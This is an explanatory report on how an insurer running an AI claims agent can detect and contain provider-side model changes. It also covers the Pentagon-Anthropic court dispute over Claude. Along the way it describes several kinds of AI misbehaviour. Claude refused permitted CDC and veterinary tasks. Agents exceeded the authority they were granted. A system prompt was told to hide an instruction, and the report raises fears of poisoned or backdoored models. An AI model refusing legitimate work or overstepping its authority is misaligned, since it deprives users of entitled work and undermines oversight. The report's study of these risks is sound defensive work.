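Missing a real change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. The prompt "x" doesn't mention malware, so it wouldn't reveal a stricter cybersecurity classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026. A one-token test could also miss a change that shortens answers without altering their first word. And if a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, a check with 250 requests would include about two faulty answers, too few to stand out. The insurer still needs regression tests on its own claims, but it can use the cheap one-token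 test to decide when to run extra ones.

Finding the cause of a change is even harder than detecting it. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. An outside observer could have mistaken this for a new set of weights.

Hidden instructions can be detectable across many outputs even when each output looks normal. Dima and colleagues added a line to a Llama model's system prompt describing it as the "darkest and saddest LLM ever" and telling it to ignore that description. Individual book reviews still looked normal, but the average sentiment score across 3,000 of them fell from 0.58 to 0.42.

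Wang and colleagues measured how often such instructions cause false alarms in tests for new weights. They left the weights of five models unchanged and added three different system prompts to each. The maximum mean discrepancy test signalled a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, while their tool-choice test did so in only one. For a customer who suspects a reseller of fraud, the tool-choice test is clearly better. An insurer that wants to know whether its letters to policyholders have changed might prefer the test that reacts to a new system prompt.

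An insurer can narrow down the cause of a change by sending the same test prompts through two routes, such as the provider's API and a cloud platform. If only the platform's answers shift, the cause probably lies with the platform. If both shift on the same day, the provider is the more likely source. The test doesn't reveal what the provider did or why.

### When the provider doesn't cooperate

The tests work best if the provider isn't trying to defeat them. The provider sees every request, including the test prompts, and decides how much information its API returns. It can stop returning log probabilities, for example, which give stronger evidence than text. Cai and colleagues conclude that no outside test based on software alone can reliably catch a provider determined to hide a substitution.

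A change can escape detection even if the provider doesn't try to fool tests. Fable 5's original hidden safeguard weakened only answers about AI development, so a tester who didn't ask about that subject would have missed it. Deliberately fooling tests would be risky for a large provider, because getting caught would probably damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

### Attestation by secure hardware

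Attestation lets the customer check what ran instead of guessing from the answers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields software and data from the rest of the machine. When the model starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and weights, which is a short code that changes if even one bit of them changes. It puts the hash in a signed report, which also certifies the key used to sign the model's answers. The insurer's software can then check the signature on each answer and compare the hash with the one it recorded on the day of its tests.

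A hash fits the insurer's problem well, even with a closed model, because it lets the insurer tell that the weights are the same as in March. It doesn't show whether the weights are any good, and the insurer can't use it to confirm independently that they belong to Claude Opus 5.5.

An attestation report covers only what the hardware measured. The provider can change classifiers or routing that run on other machines without affecting the report. Attestation also doesn't prevent an update or show whether it is harmful. The customer still has to trust the chip maker and the provider's initial setup of the system. Ristea and Mavroudis note that attestation offers no protection if the provider controls the entire attestation system.

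The provider would have to supply suitable chips, signed reports and a way for outsiders to match each hash to known software. Cai and colleagues argue that this requires open-source serving software, which a provider may not want to publish. Reporting separate hashes for the weights and the serving software would also help. Otherwise, routine maintenance could produce new reports as often as OpenAI's pinned snapshots produced new codes, and customers would learn to ignore the reports.

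Speed seems to be a smaller obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced tokens per second by about 3 percent and delayed the first token by 11 milliseconds. With a single request, speed fell by about 15 percent. The slowdown could be different for a frontier model spread over many chips. Cryptographic proofs that need no special hardware are much further from practical use. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that one such system took several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

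The Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia sells have the necessary protection built in. But in May 2026 Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that the infrastructure for managing the keys at commercial scale didn't yet exist for AI systems. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that its provider can attest the answers it gives. The insurer should ask which layers an attestation report would cover and who, apart from the provider, could verify it.

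## Pinning, testing, limiting and switching

While the model stays on the provider's servers, the insurer can still protect its agent by pinning a snapshot, testing the agent whenever something changes, limiting what the agent can do, and keeping a second provider ready.

### What a pin holds still

Pinning a model keeps its weights the same, but the classifiers, routing and serving software around them can still change. In summer 2026, researchers measured a change under a pinned model name.

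*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same moral dilemmas in June and again in August, using a model name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. At the low effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59 percent of the June trials and in none of the August trials. By August it had also begun to refuse two veterinary dilemmas. The order of the answer options had roughly half as much influence as in June, though that estimate comes from only 11 matched groups, and a related measure didn't change. The researchers found no notice of these changes and couldn't tell which part of the serving system had caused them.

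A claims agent running at low effort could have lost its reasoning in the same way, with no change to its code or pinned model version. Such shifts may be unusual, since 98.8 percent of the answers agreed when the same researchers sent identical prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 two weeks apart.

Ordinary variation in traffic also has a small effect on a model's output. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, under nine serving configurations. Changing only the number of requests the server processed together changed the highest-scoring token on 1 percent of prompts. On most of these prompts, two tokens were nearly tied, so an insurer would see the effect in borderline claims and hardly at all in its average score.

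A provider can also remove an option from a model that it keeps in service. According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic scheduled the removal of fast mode from Claude Opus 4.8 for 30 November 2026. After that date, requests for fast mode on Opus 4.8 return an error.

By staying on an old model, the insurer also keeps known faults and misses security improvements. If it skips several versions, the eventual move is larger and may have to happen just before the old model is retired. A pin is most useful for choosing when to change models. An insurer that starts testing a successor soon after its release can move once the test results are good enough, and still has time to reject it.

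FINOS recommends that financial firms record every pinned version in a register and repeat their acceptance tests after material changes. This industry guidance includes no figures on how well it works.

### Building tests from old claims

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of regression tests that runs automatically whenever the provider, the model version, the prompt or the document collection changes. The wording of the answers may vary, but the tests check for broken rules, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals. The company then accepts the update or rolls it back.

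OpenAI's *Working with evals* also advises customers to test when they upgrade a model. But the insurer should keep its tests on its own systems, because OpenAI has been closing the platform the guide describes and now directs customers to a separate tool called Promptfoo.

The insurer can draw the test claims at random from its recent logs, remove the policyholders' names and account numbers, and ask experienced claims handlers to record the right outcome for each. It can't use the logged decisions as the right outcomes, because the old agent got some of them wrong and a new model that corrected those mistakes would appear to fail.

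The test suite should include cases the old model got wrong, but not only those. They can reveal improvements but not negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Rare cases, such as malware claims, need a separate score.

In the carpet claim, software can check the tool calls exactly, confirming that the agent looked up the right policy and requested 340, as a number, for the right claim. The test suite should also include legitimate claims that the agent might wrongly refuse, such as a burglary that involved an assault, and check for the code that marks a refusal. It also needs cases the agent should refuse, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay.

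In tests of whole tasks, the agent works from the first document to the final letter in a copy of the insurer's systems, where the payment service moves no money. Replaying recorded answers from the policy database would be cheaper, but the recording has no answer if the new model looks up something the old one never did.

Letters are harder to grade, and many companies have another model do it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. The judge makes some of the same mistakes, so it marks them as correct. The insurer should compare the judge's grades with its own staff's before relying on the judge.

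Test settings also have to match those in live use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that a reasoning model can pass a test with its reasoning on and fail with it off. In the study of moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 480 requests about the veterinary cases when it had a fixed budget for thinking, but refused nearly all of them with thinking off or at low effort.

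Testing only the claims that an update is likely to break would save work, but nobody has a dependable way to identify them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence best predicted regressions on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions worked better on harder mathematics and code.

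### How many claims a test needs

Suppose the current agent handles 95 percent of claims correctly, and the insurer wants to know whether a new model would lower this to 93 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. If it tests each version on separate claims, the number it needs per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

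where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent chance. The result is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 claims per version. A test that looks only for a fall, and ignores improvements, needs about 1,740.

Smaller falls take many more claims to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall to 90 percent takes about 430 claims per version, but detecting a fall to 94 percent takes about 8,100.

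Running both versions on the same claims usually takes far fewer. If the insurer happens to draw many difficult claims, they are difficult for both versions, so they don't distort the comparison. Only the claims on which one version succeeds and the other fails show a difference. If *b* is the negative flip rate and *c* is the share of claims that only the new version gets right, the number of claims is

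*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

The success rate falls by two percentage points in every row of the table.

| Test design | *b* | *c* | Claims to label | Runs of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims for each version | – | – | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| Same claims, versions fail mostly on the same ones | 3% | 1% | 780 | 1,560 |
| Same claims, less overlap | 5% | 3% | 1,560 | 3,120 |
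| Same claims, failures unrelated | 6.65% | 4.65% | 2,200 | 4,400 |

This can save a lot of staff time. If a claims handler needs five minutes to decide the right outcome of a claim, 4,400 claims take about 367 hours and 780 take 65. The insurer doesn't know *b* and *c* in advance, but it can estimate them from the first few hundred claims.

Running the agents also costs money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that one long, complex agent run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The 7,605 runs in the paper's experiments cost only $227 in total, or about 3 cents each, and a carpet claim with three calls to the model would probably cost closer to that.

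Bhardwaj cut the number of runs by 78 percent with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each run and stops as soon as one conclusion is clear enough. If the evidence is still too weak, the result is "inconclusive" rather than a pass. He also compared records of how agents worked, such as which tools they used. In one experiment, this detected 86 percent of the changes, while counting passes and failures detected none. However, a change in how an agent works may be harmless to the policyholder, and Bhardwaj is an independent researcher testing his own software.

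A good result still covers only the kinds of claim in the suite, on the system as it was that day.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Shadow running lets the insurer try a new version on live claims without letting it decide them. The old agent handles each claim as usual. The new agent receives a copy, and the insurer records what that agent would have done. The new agent can read the policy database, but it must not pay anyone or send letters, so the insurer can't learn how policyholders would have replied to the agent's questions. The insurer also pays for two agents during the trial.

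In a gradual release, the insurer has the new version decide a small share of claims, perhaps 5 percent, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The insurer should keep each claim with the same version from start to finish.

At 1,000 claims a week, 5 percent is 50 claims. An agent with a 95 percent success rate would get two or three wrong, and one with 93 percent would get three or four wrong, so the insurer couldn't tell them apart. But if the new version wrote amounts in a format the payment software couldn't read, most of the 50 would fail and the other 950 would be unaffected. The first stage therefore catches large failures, but the insurer has to rely on the regression suite to detect small drops in the success rate.

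*Your Model Update Is a Breaking Change*, another post on tianpan.co, recommends that customers who use an alias send some requests to an older snapshot and compare the answers with those from the alias. It also recommends running a small set of test prompts every day and logging which model answered each request. This is sensible advice from a practitioner, but the post doesn't measure how many faults these steps catch.

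If the new version does badly, the insurer can roll back by sending new claims to the old one again. It needs the old snapshot and the prompt, settings and tool descriptions that went with it, because it may have rewritten those for the new model. A rollback doesn't recover payments or withdraw letters that have already gone out.

Rolling back also works only while the provider serves the old model. OpenAI scheduled the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026. An insurer that moved its last claims from that snapshot to a successor on 1 December would have ten days to roll back. After that, it could only repair the new agent, try another model or give the claims to its staff. To have a month to roll back, it would have had to finish the move by 11 November.

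### Limits outside the model

Pinning and testing make a bad change less likely to reach policyholders, and limits reduce the damage it can do if it does.

A prompt that forbids payments above €500 isn't enough, because the model may not follow it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that exceeded the authority they had been given for a task, such as which data or tools they could use. In tasks where an agent exceeded its authority at least once in four runs, it did so in 83 to 86 percent of the runs on average. Running the same task again is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, and the insurer's own software has to block unauthorized actions.

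For the claims agent, that means a payment service that the insurer controls and whose passwords the model never sees. When the agent requests €340 for the carpet, the service checks that the claim exists, that the amount is within the limit, that the bank account matches the insurer's records and that nobody has already paid the claim. Above €500, a claims handler has to approve the exact amount and recipient, so the agent can't use the approval for a different payment.

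The payment service also writes the log, which records the agent's request, the model name in the provider's response, the version of the prompt and the result of each check. If the agent wrote the log itself, a fault in the model could corrupt the evidence of that fault. All these checks would still work if the provider replaced the model halfway through a claim.

A faulty agent could still lose a lot of money while staying within its limits. With 1,000 claims a week and a cap of €500, it could pay out up to €500,000 a week. A weekly limit of €250,000 would halve that, but it might also delay valid payments after a storm. The cap has to apply to the total paid on each claim, or the agent could settle a €900 repair in two payments of €450.

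Payment caps also don't protect a policyholder whose valid claim the agent refuses. The insurer could let the agent approve small claims but send every refusal to a person. If the agent refuses 200 claims a week and each review takes five minutes, this adds about 17 hours of work a week. That seems worthwhile, since a wrongly refused policyholder may give up and the insurer would never find out about the mistake.

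Other failures pass through channels the agent needs for its work. It may tell a policyholder that her policy covers flooding when it doesn't, or include another customer's details in a letter. Software can check the recipient and search for account numbers, but it can't reliably judge whether the advice is right. Human approval can also become less reliable over time, because a handler who has approved several hundred correct requests may stop reading them carefully and miss a new model's first bad request, which will look much like the others.

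### What a gateway doesn't carry over

Limits can't keep the agent running if the provider suspends the insurer's account or withdraws the model. The insurer needs a backup model for that, already tested and preferably from another company.

Many companies connect to several providers through a gateway, a program that forwards requests and lets engineers change the model by editing one line. But the engineers have usually tailored the rest of the agent to the first model, which helps explain why most swaps in VentureBeat's October survey took weeks.

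A prompt written for one model may not suit another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts that researchers had optimized for one model on other models, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the prompts had no effect or made the results worse, and accuracy fell by 1.4 percent on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found better results with chess puzzles. Of 49 combinations in which one model used another's prompt, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two stayed the same.

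Neither result is alarming, but both come from short, self-contained problems. An agent's prompt also has to guide tool calls over several steps, so the insurer has to run its own regression tests on the second model.

The technical format can cause more trouble than the wording. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets customers try Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. The table shows how the service handles some features a claims agent might rely on.

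| The insurer's software | Anthropic's compatibility service |
|---|---|
| Attaches an invoice as a file | Returns an error |
| Requires tool calls to follow a strict format | Ignores the requirement |
| Forces the model to use a tool | Returns an error on the newest models |
| Sets the reasoning effort | Ignores the setting |
| Sets a temperature below 1 | Returns an error on Claude 4.7 and later models |
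| Adds system instructions partway through a conversation | Moves them to the beginning |
| Asks for token probabilities | Ignores the request |
| Reads OpenAI's field for refusals | Always leaves the field empty |

The silent differences are harder to notice than the errors and more dangerous, because the agent keeps working under different conditions. If the insurer uses token probabilities to detect model changes, that check also stops working. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that without a strict format, Claude may send a number as text or leave out a required field, either of which could break a payment request. Anthropic's own API offers strict formats, so the insurer can avoid most of these problems by writing a separate connection for Claude, but it then has to maintain two connections.

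Stored state is even harder to move, partly because providers encrypt the model's reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* says that a request to Gemini 3 fails if the customer doesn't send back the encrypted record that came with a tool call. A conversation that began on another company's model has no such record. Google provides a dummy value that skips the check, but strongly discourages this workaround. In *Gemini 3 "Thought signature is not valid"*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer reports that tool calls through the OpenRouter gateway worked with Claude and GPT models but failed with Gemini 3. The developer couldn't find the encrypted record in the gateway's responses.

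Stored conversations may not carry over automatically, even between one company's products. OpenAI scheduled its Assistants API for shutdown on 26 August 2026, and its *Assistants migration guide* states that the company won't provide an automated tool to move conversations to the API's successor. The guide tells customers to turn their assistants into reusable prompts, but OpenAI has been withdrawing those too.

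The insurer can use its own records to restart an unfinished claim from the beginning on the second model. This is safer than continuing halfway through, and the payment service checks for earlier payments so that the insurer doesn't pay twice.

The insurer also needs to use the second provider regularly, for example by sending it 2 percent of live claims and rerunning the regression suite there every month. Otherwise the standby model may have changed or disappeared by the time the insurer needs it. An insurer that had only named the Gemini 2.5 models in its emergency plan would have been unable to use them after Google limited them to existing users in September 2026.

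### Failures that two models share

A second provider helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33 percent. In a comparison of 349 models, the average was 42 percent, whereas random choice would give 13 percent.

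Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the software company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The data are from 2025 and cover exam questions and the rating of job applications, so the figures for claims agents could be quite different.

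This matters most if the insurer uses the second model to check the first. Suppose each model sorts claims into four categories, both get the same 20 claims wrong, and a person reviews any claim on which they disagree. If each model picked a wrong category at random, they would disagree on about 13 of the 20. If they instead give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, only 8 reach a person and 12 errors go unnoticed. The insurer can use its own regression suite to measure how often the models make the same errors, and it may do better with a slightly less accurate second model that fails on different claims.

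Shared mistakes matter less if the second model is only for emergencies, but the two routes can still fail together. If each provider is unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are down at the same time for about one minute in a 30-day month. If both are reached through a gateway that is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, the gateway adds about 43 minutes of downtime. The insurer's software should therefore be able to reach the second provider without the gateway.

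When a large provider fails, many of its customers may switch to the same alternative at once and hit its usage limits. The insurer's last fallback is its own staff. At 15 minutes a claim, 1,000 claims take 250 hours, or a week's work for six or seven people who still know how to process claims themselves.

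## Holding a fixed copy, and the Pentagon dispute over Claude

Pinning, testing and a second provider all leave the model on somebody else's servers. If the insurer wants to be the only one who can change its model, it has to hold a copy itself. It can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. For a closed model such as Claude, it needs the provider's agreement to install a copy in an environment that the provider can't reach. The US military used Claude this way. When it got into a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, two federal courts had to consider what a provider can still do to a model it has handed over.

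### Open weights on the insurer's own machines

The insurer downloads the weights once and records their hash, so it can check later that they haven't changed. The developer can't retire that copy or put a classifier in front of it. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 worked because Anthropic was running the model for its customers. A developer has no comparable way to recall files that people have already downloaded.

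The insurer also becomes responsible for the systems around the weights. Serving settings can change borderline answers, so the insurer has to keep the serving software and its settings fixed too, and test any update before deploying it. It has to run its own safety classifiers if it wants any, and it loses the protection of a provider that sees attacks on many customers at once.

In return, it can fine-tune the model on its own past claims and keep the result for as long as it likes, because nobody can retire the base model.

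Chips are the main expense. The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8, so 70 billion parameters at 16 bits need 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would nearly fill two. Conversations in progress also need memory, so four chips would be more comfortable. Suppose each chip rents for €3 an hour and the insurer handles 52,000 claims a year.

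| Model | Chips | Hours a year | Cost a year | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1 | 8,760 | €26,280 | €0.51 |
| 70 billion, 16 bits, office hours only | 4 | 2,080 | €24,960 | €0.48 |
| 70 billion, 16 bits, day and night | 4 | 8,760 | €105,120 | €2.02 |
| 1 trillion, 8 bits, day and night | 16 | 8,760 | €420,480 | €8.09 |

If a hosted model costs 5 cents a claim, the same work costs €2,600 a year. The four chips would be cheaper only above about 2.1 million claims a year, or 40,000 a week. The table also leaves out spare machines and the engineers who maintain the system. Still, €2 is not much to spend on deciding a €340 claim, so cost alone needn't rule out using the chips.

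A weaker model's mistakes could cost the insurer more than the chips do. The best open-weight models usually trail the best hosted ones by some months, but the insurer should measure the gap on its own claims. If the open model gets two more claims in every hundred wrong, it will make 1,040 extra mistakes a year. Correcting them at €100 each would cost €104,000, about as much as running the four chips day and night. There may be no gap on a carpet claim. The gap would matter more for a hospital agent that needs twenty steps, because small losses in accuracy at each step add up.

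### Open weights on somebody else's machines

Many companies instead rent access to open-weight models from a hosting company, which is far cheaper at low volumes. But the host can still change how it runs the model or replace it with another. In the 2025 study of 189 endpoints, most of the suspected changes involved open-weight models.

The insurer can avoid this by renting bare machines and installing the model itself. Even if it uses the host's service, it can keep its own copy of the weights and take them elsewhere if the answers get worse.

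| Arrangement | Who can replace the weights in use? | Who can stop the model? | Can the deployer retrain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned closed model on the provider's API | The provider, though it promises not to | The provider | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Open weights at a hosting company | The host | The host | Yes, on other machines |
| Closed model in an isolated environment | Whoever runs the environment, with versions from the provider | Whoever runs the environment | Usually not |
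| Open weights on the deployer's machines | The deployer | The deployer | Yes |

### How the military held Claude

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers and supplies through partner platforms. The most detailed public account of the arrangement is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

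Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or to one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the Department test each new model before the Department approves it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests, and it can't see the Department's prompts afterwards. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

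In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can intervene. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Lin found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. Still, the agency had legitimate work to do and had to wait for its provider to fix the problem.

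An insurer could ask for an isolated copy of a closed model but probably wouldn't get one. The weights are among a provider's most valuable assets, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying. The Pentagon was an unusually attractive customer. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years, and it had already given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

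### The "any lawful use" term

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing the use of Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

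Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The Department held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto anything the law permits.

The Department's complaint was partly practical. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its prohibitions only if the Department called the company in real time to ask for one, a condition to which a commander could reasonably object. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*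 (2026) cites media reports in the court record that connect the questioning with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody has identified any step Anthropic took to stop it.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's term. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

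The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formalized the label on 3 March under two laws, and the Department set a 180-day limit for removing Claude from its systems.

### Whether Anthropic could interfere

Michael set out the technical case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation if the company thought its prohibitions had been broken. He also feared that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data.

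Much of this would be true of a model on Anthropic's own API, but the Department held its own copy. Lin found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model can't degrade or change by itself, and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Department tests and approves it.

These findings rest on sworn statements from two Anthropic executives, not on an independent inspection of the Department's systems. That would be a serious weakness if the government had disputed the statements, but it offered no contrary evidence, even though it had access to the systems and a strong incentive to look for it. Its lawyers also relied on one of the statements to describe the testing.

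The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risks of model updates. The government later said in a filing that real-time access wasn't its "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly "poisoned".

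Lin answered this later argument by noting that the Department tests every new model on the kinds of task it plans to use the model for, and that nothing in the evidence suggested the tests were inadequate. The Department also decides when to install a new model, so a worry about future versions couldn't justify acting without warning. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, which left only the claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

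Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, which violated the company's right to free speech. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal label to say they were "very close" to a deal. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had broken the procurement law it relied on. She set aside the label under that law and blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. But she didn't require the Department to buy Claude, and noted that nobody disputed its right to choose another supplier.

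### The appeals court's answer

Only the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit can review the label under the second law, so the challenge went straight there. In April the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The two judges formed the majority that ruled for the Department on 25 September.

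In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas gave three main reasons for finding a security risk. Anthropic trains Claude with restrictions that prevent it from doing certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. And the disagreement over the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

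A provider can influence a model without a remote off switch. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic denied having such a switch, the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training. The majority reasoned that the Department can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail.

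The majority's first reason is sound as far as it goes, because a model can refuse a task even if its maker has no connection to it. The past refusals are weaker evidence. The majority was probably thinking of the CDC, where the refusals came from a commercial model, so they give the Department little evidence about Claude Gov. The third reason is partly about the contract, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military systems, so it could object or sue but could not stop the model from running.

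The majority also accepted that the Department could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It rejected the free speech claim because it believed the Department had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term, not on the company's opinions about regulating AI. It left the president and the defense secretary to weigh the military risks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

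### Two laws with different definitions

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because each court applied a different law.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first enacted in the 2011 defense authorization act | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
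| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a covered product |
| Does an openly stated restriction count? | No, because the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, whatever the motive |
| Result | Label set aside | Label upheld |

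The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny. But the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority found a dispute over a contract term.

The reach of the 2018 act depends largely on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without bad intent. Training a model to refuse certain requests fits that definition, and every large provider does this, so the definition could in principle cover all of them. As a safeguard, the act requires the head of the agency to find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive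 measure is reasonably available.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She interpreted "manipulate" based on the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and the law's history. According to CCIA, she read it to cover "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On that reading, a supplier that openly states and enforces its restrictions falls outside the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she found that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which appears to be a mistake.

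Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming an official security threat. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the best short case for the government. The institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the appeal, argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on access can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That is true, and an insurer could say the same of its own provider. But it is a reason to change suppliers, which the Department could do without calling Anthropic a security risk. The Department told Lin that changing suppliers wouldn't remove Claude from its contractors' products. She found no such explanation in the original decision, and existing rules already seemed to offer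 ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full court to rehear the appeal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also objected that the secretary had skipped the advance notice Congress requires. The majority had treated any such error as harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change the secretary's mind.

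The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast. Unless the court acts, the Department and its contractors can't use Claude in military work, though other agencies can use it.

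### What training put in, and the next version

Neither ruling gives a deployer reason to fear that someone will secretly alter a copy it holds in isolation. The Department's better argument was about what Anthropic had already put into the model and what it might put into the next one, and holding a fixed copy doesn't help with either.

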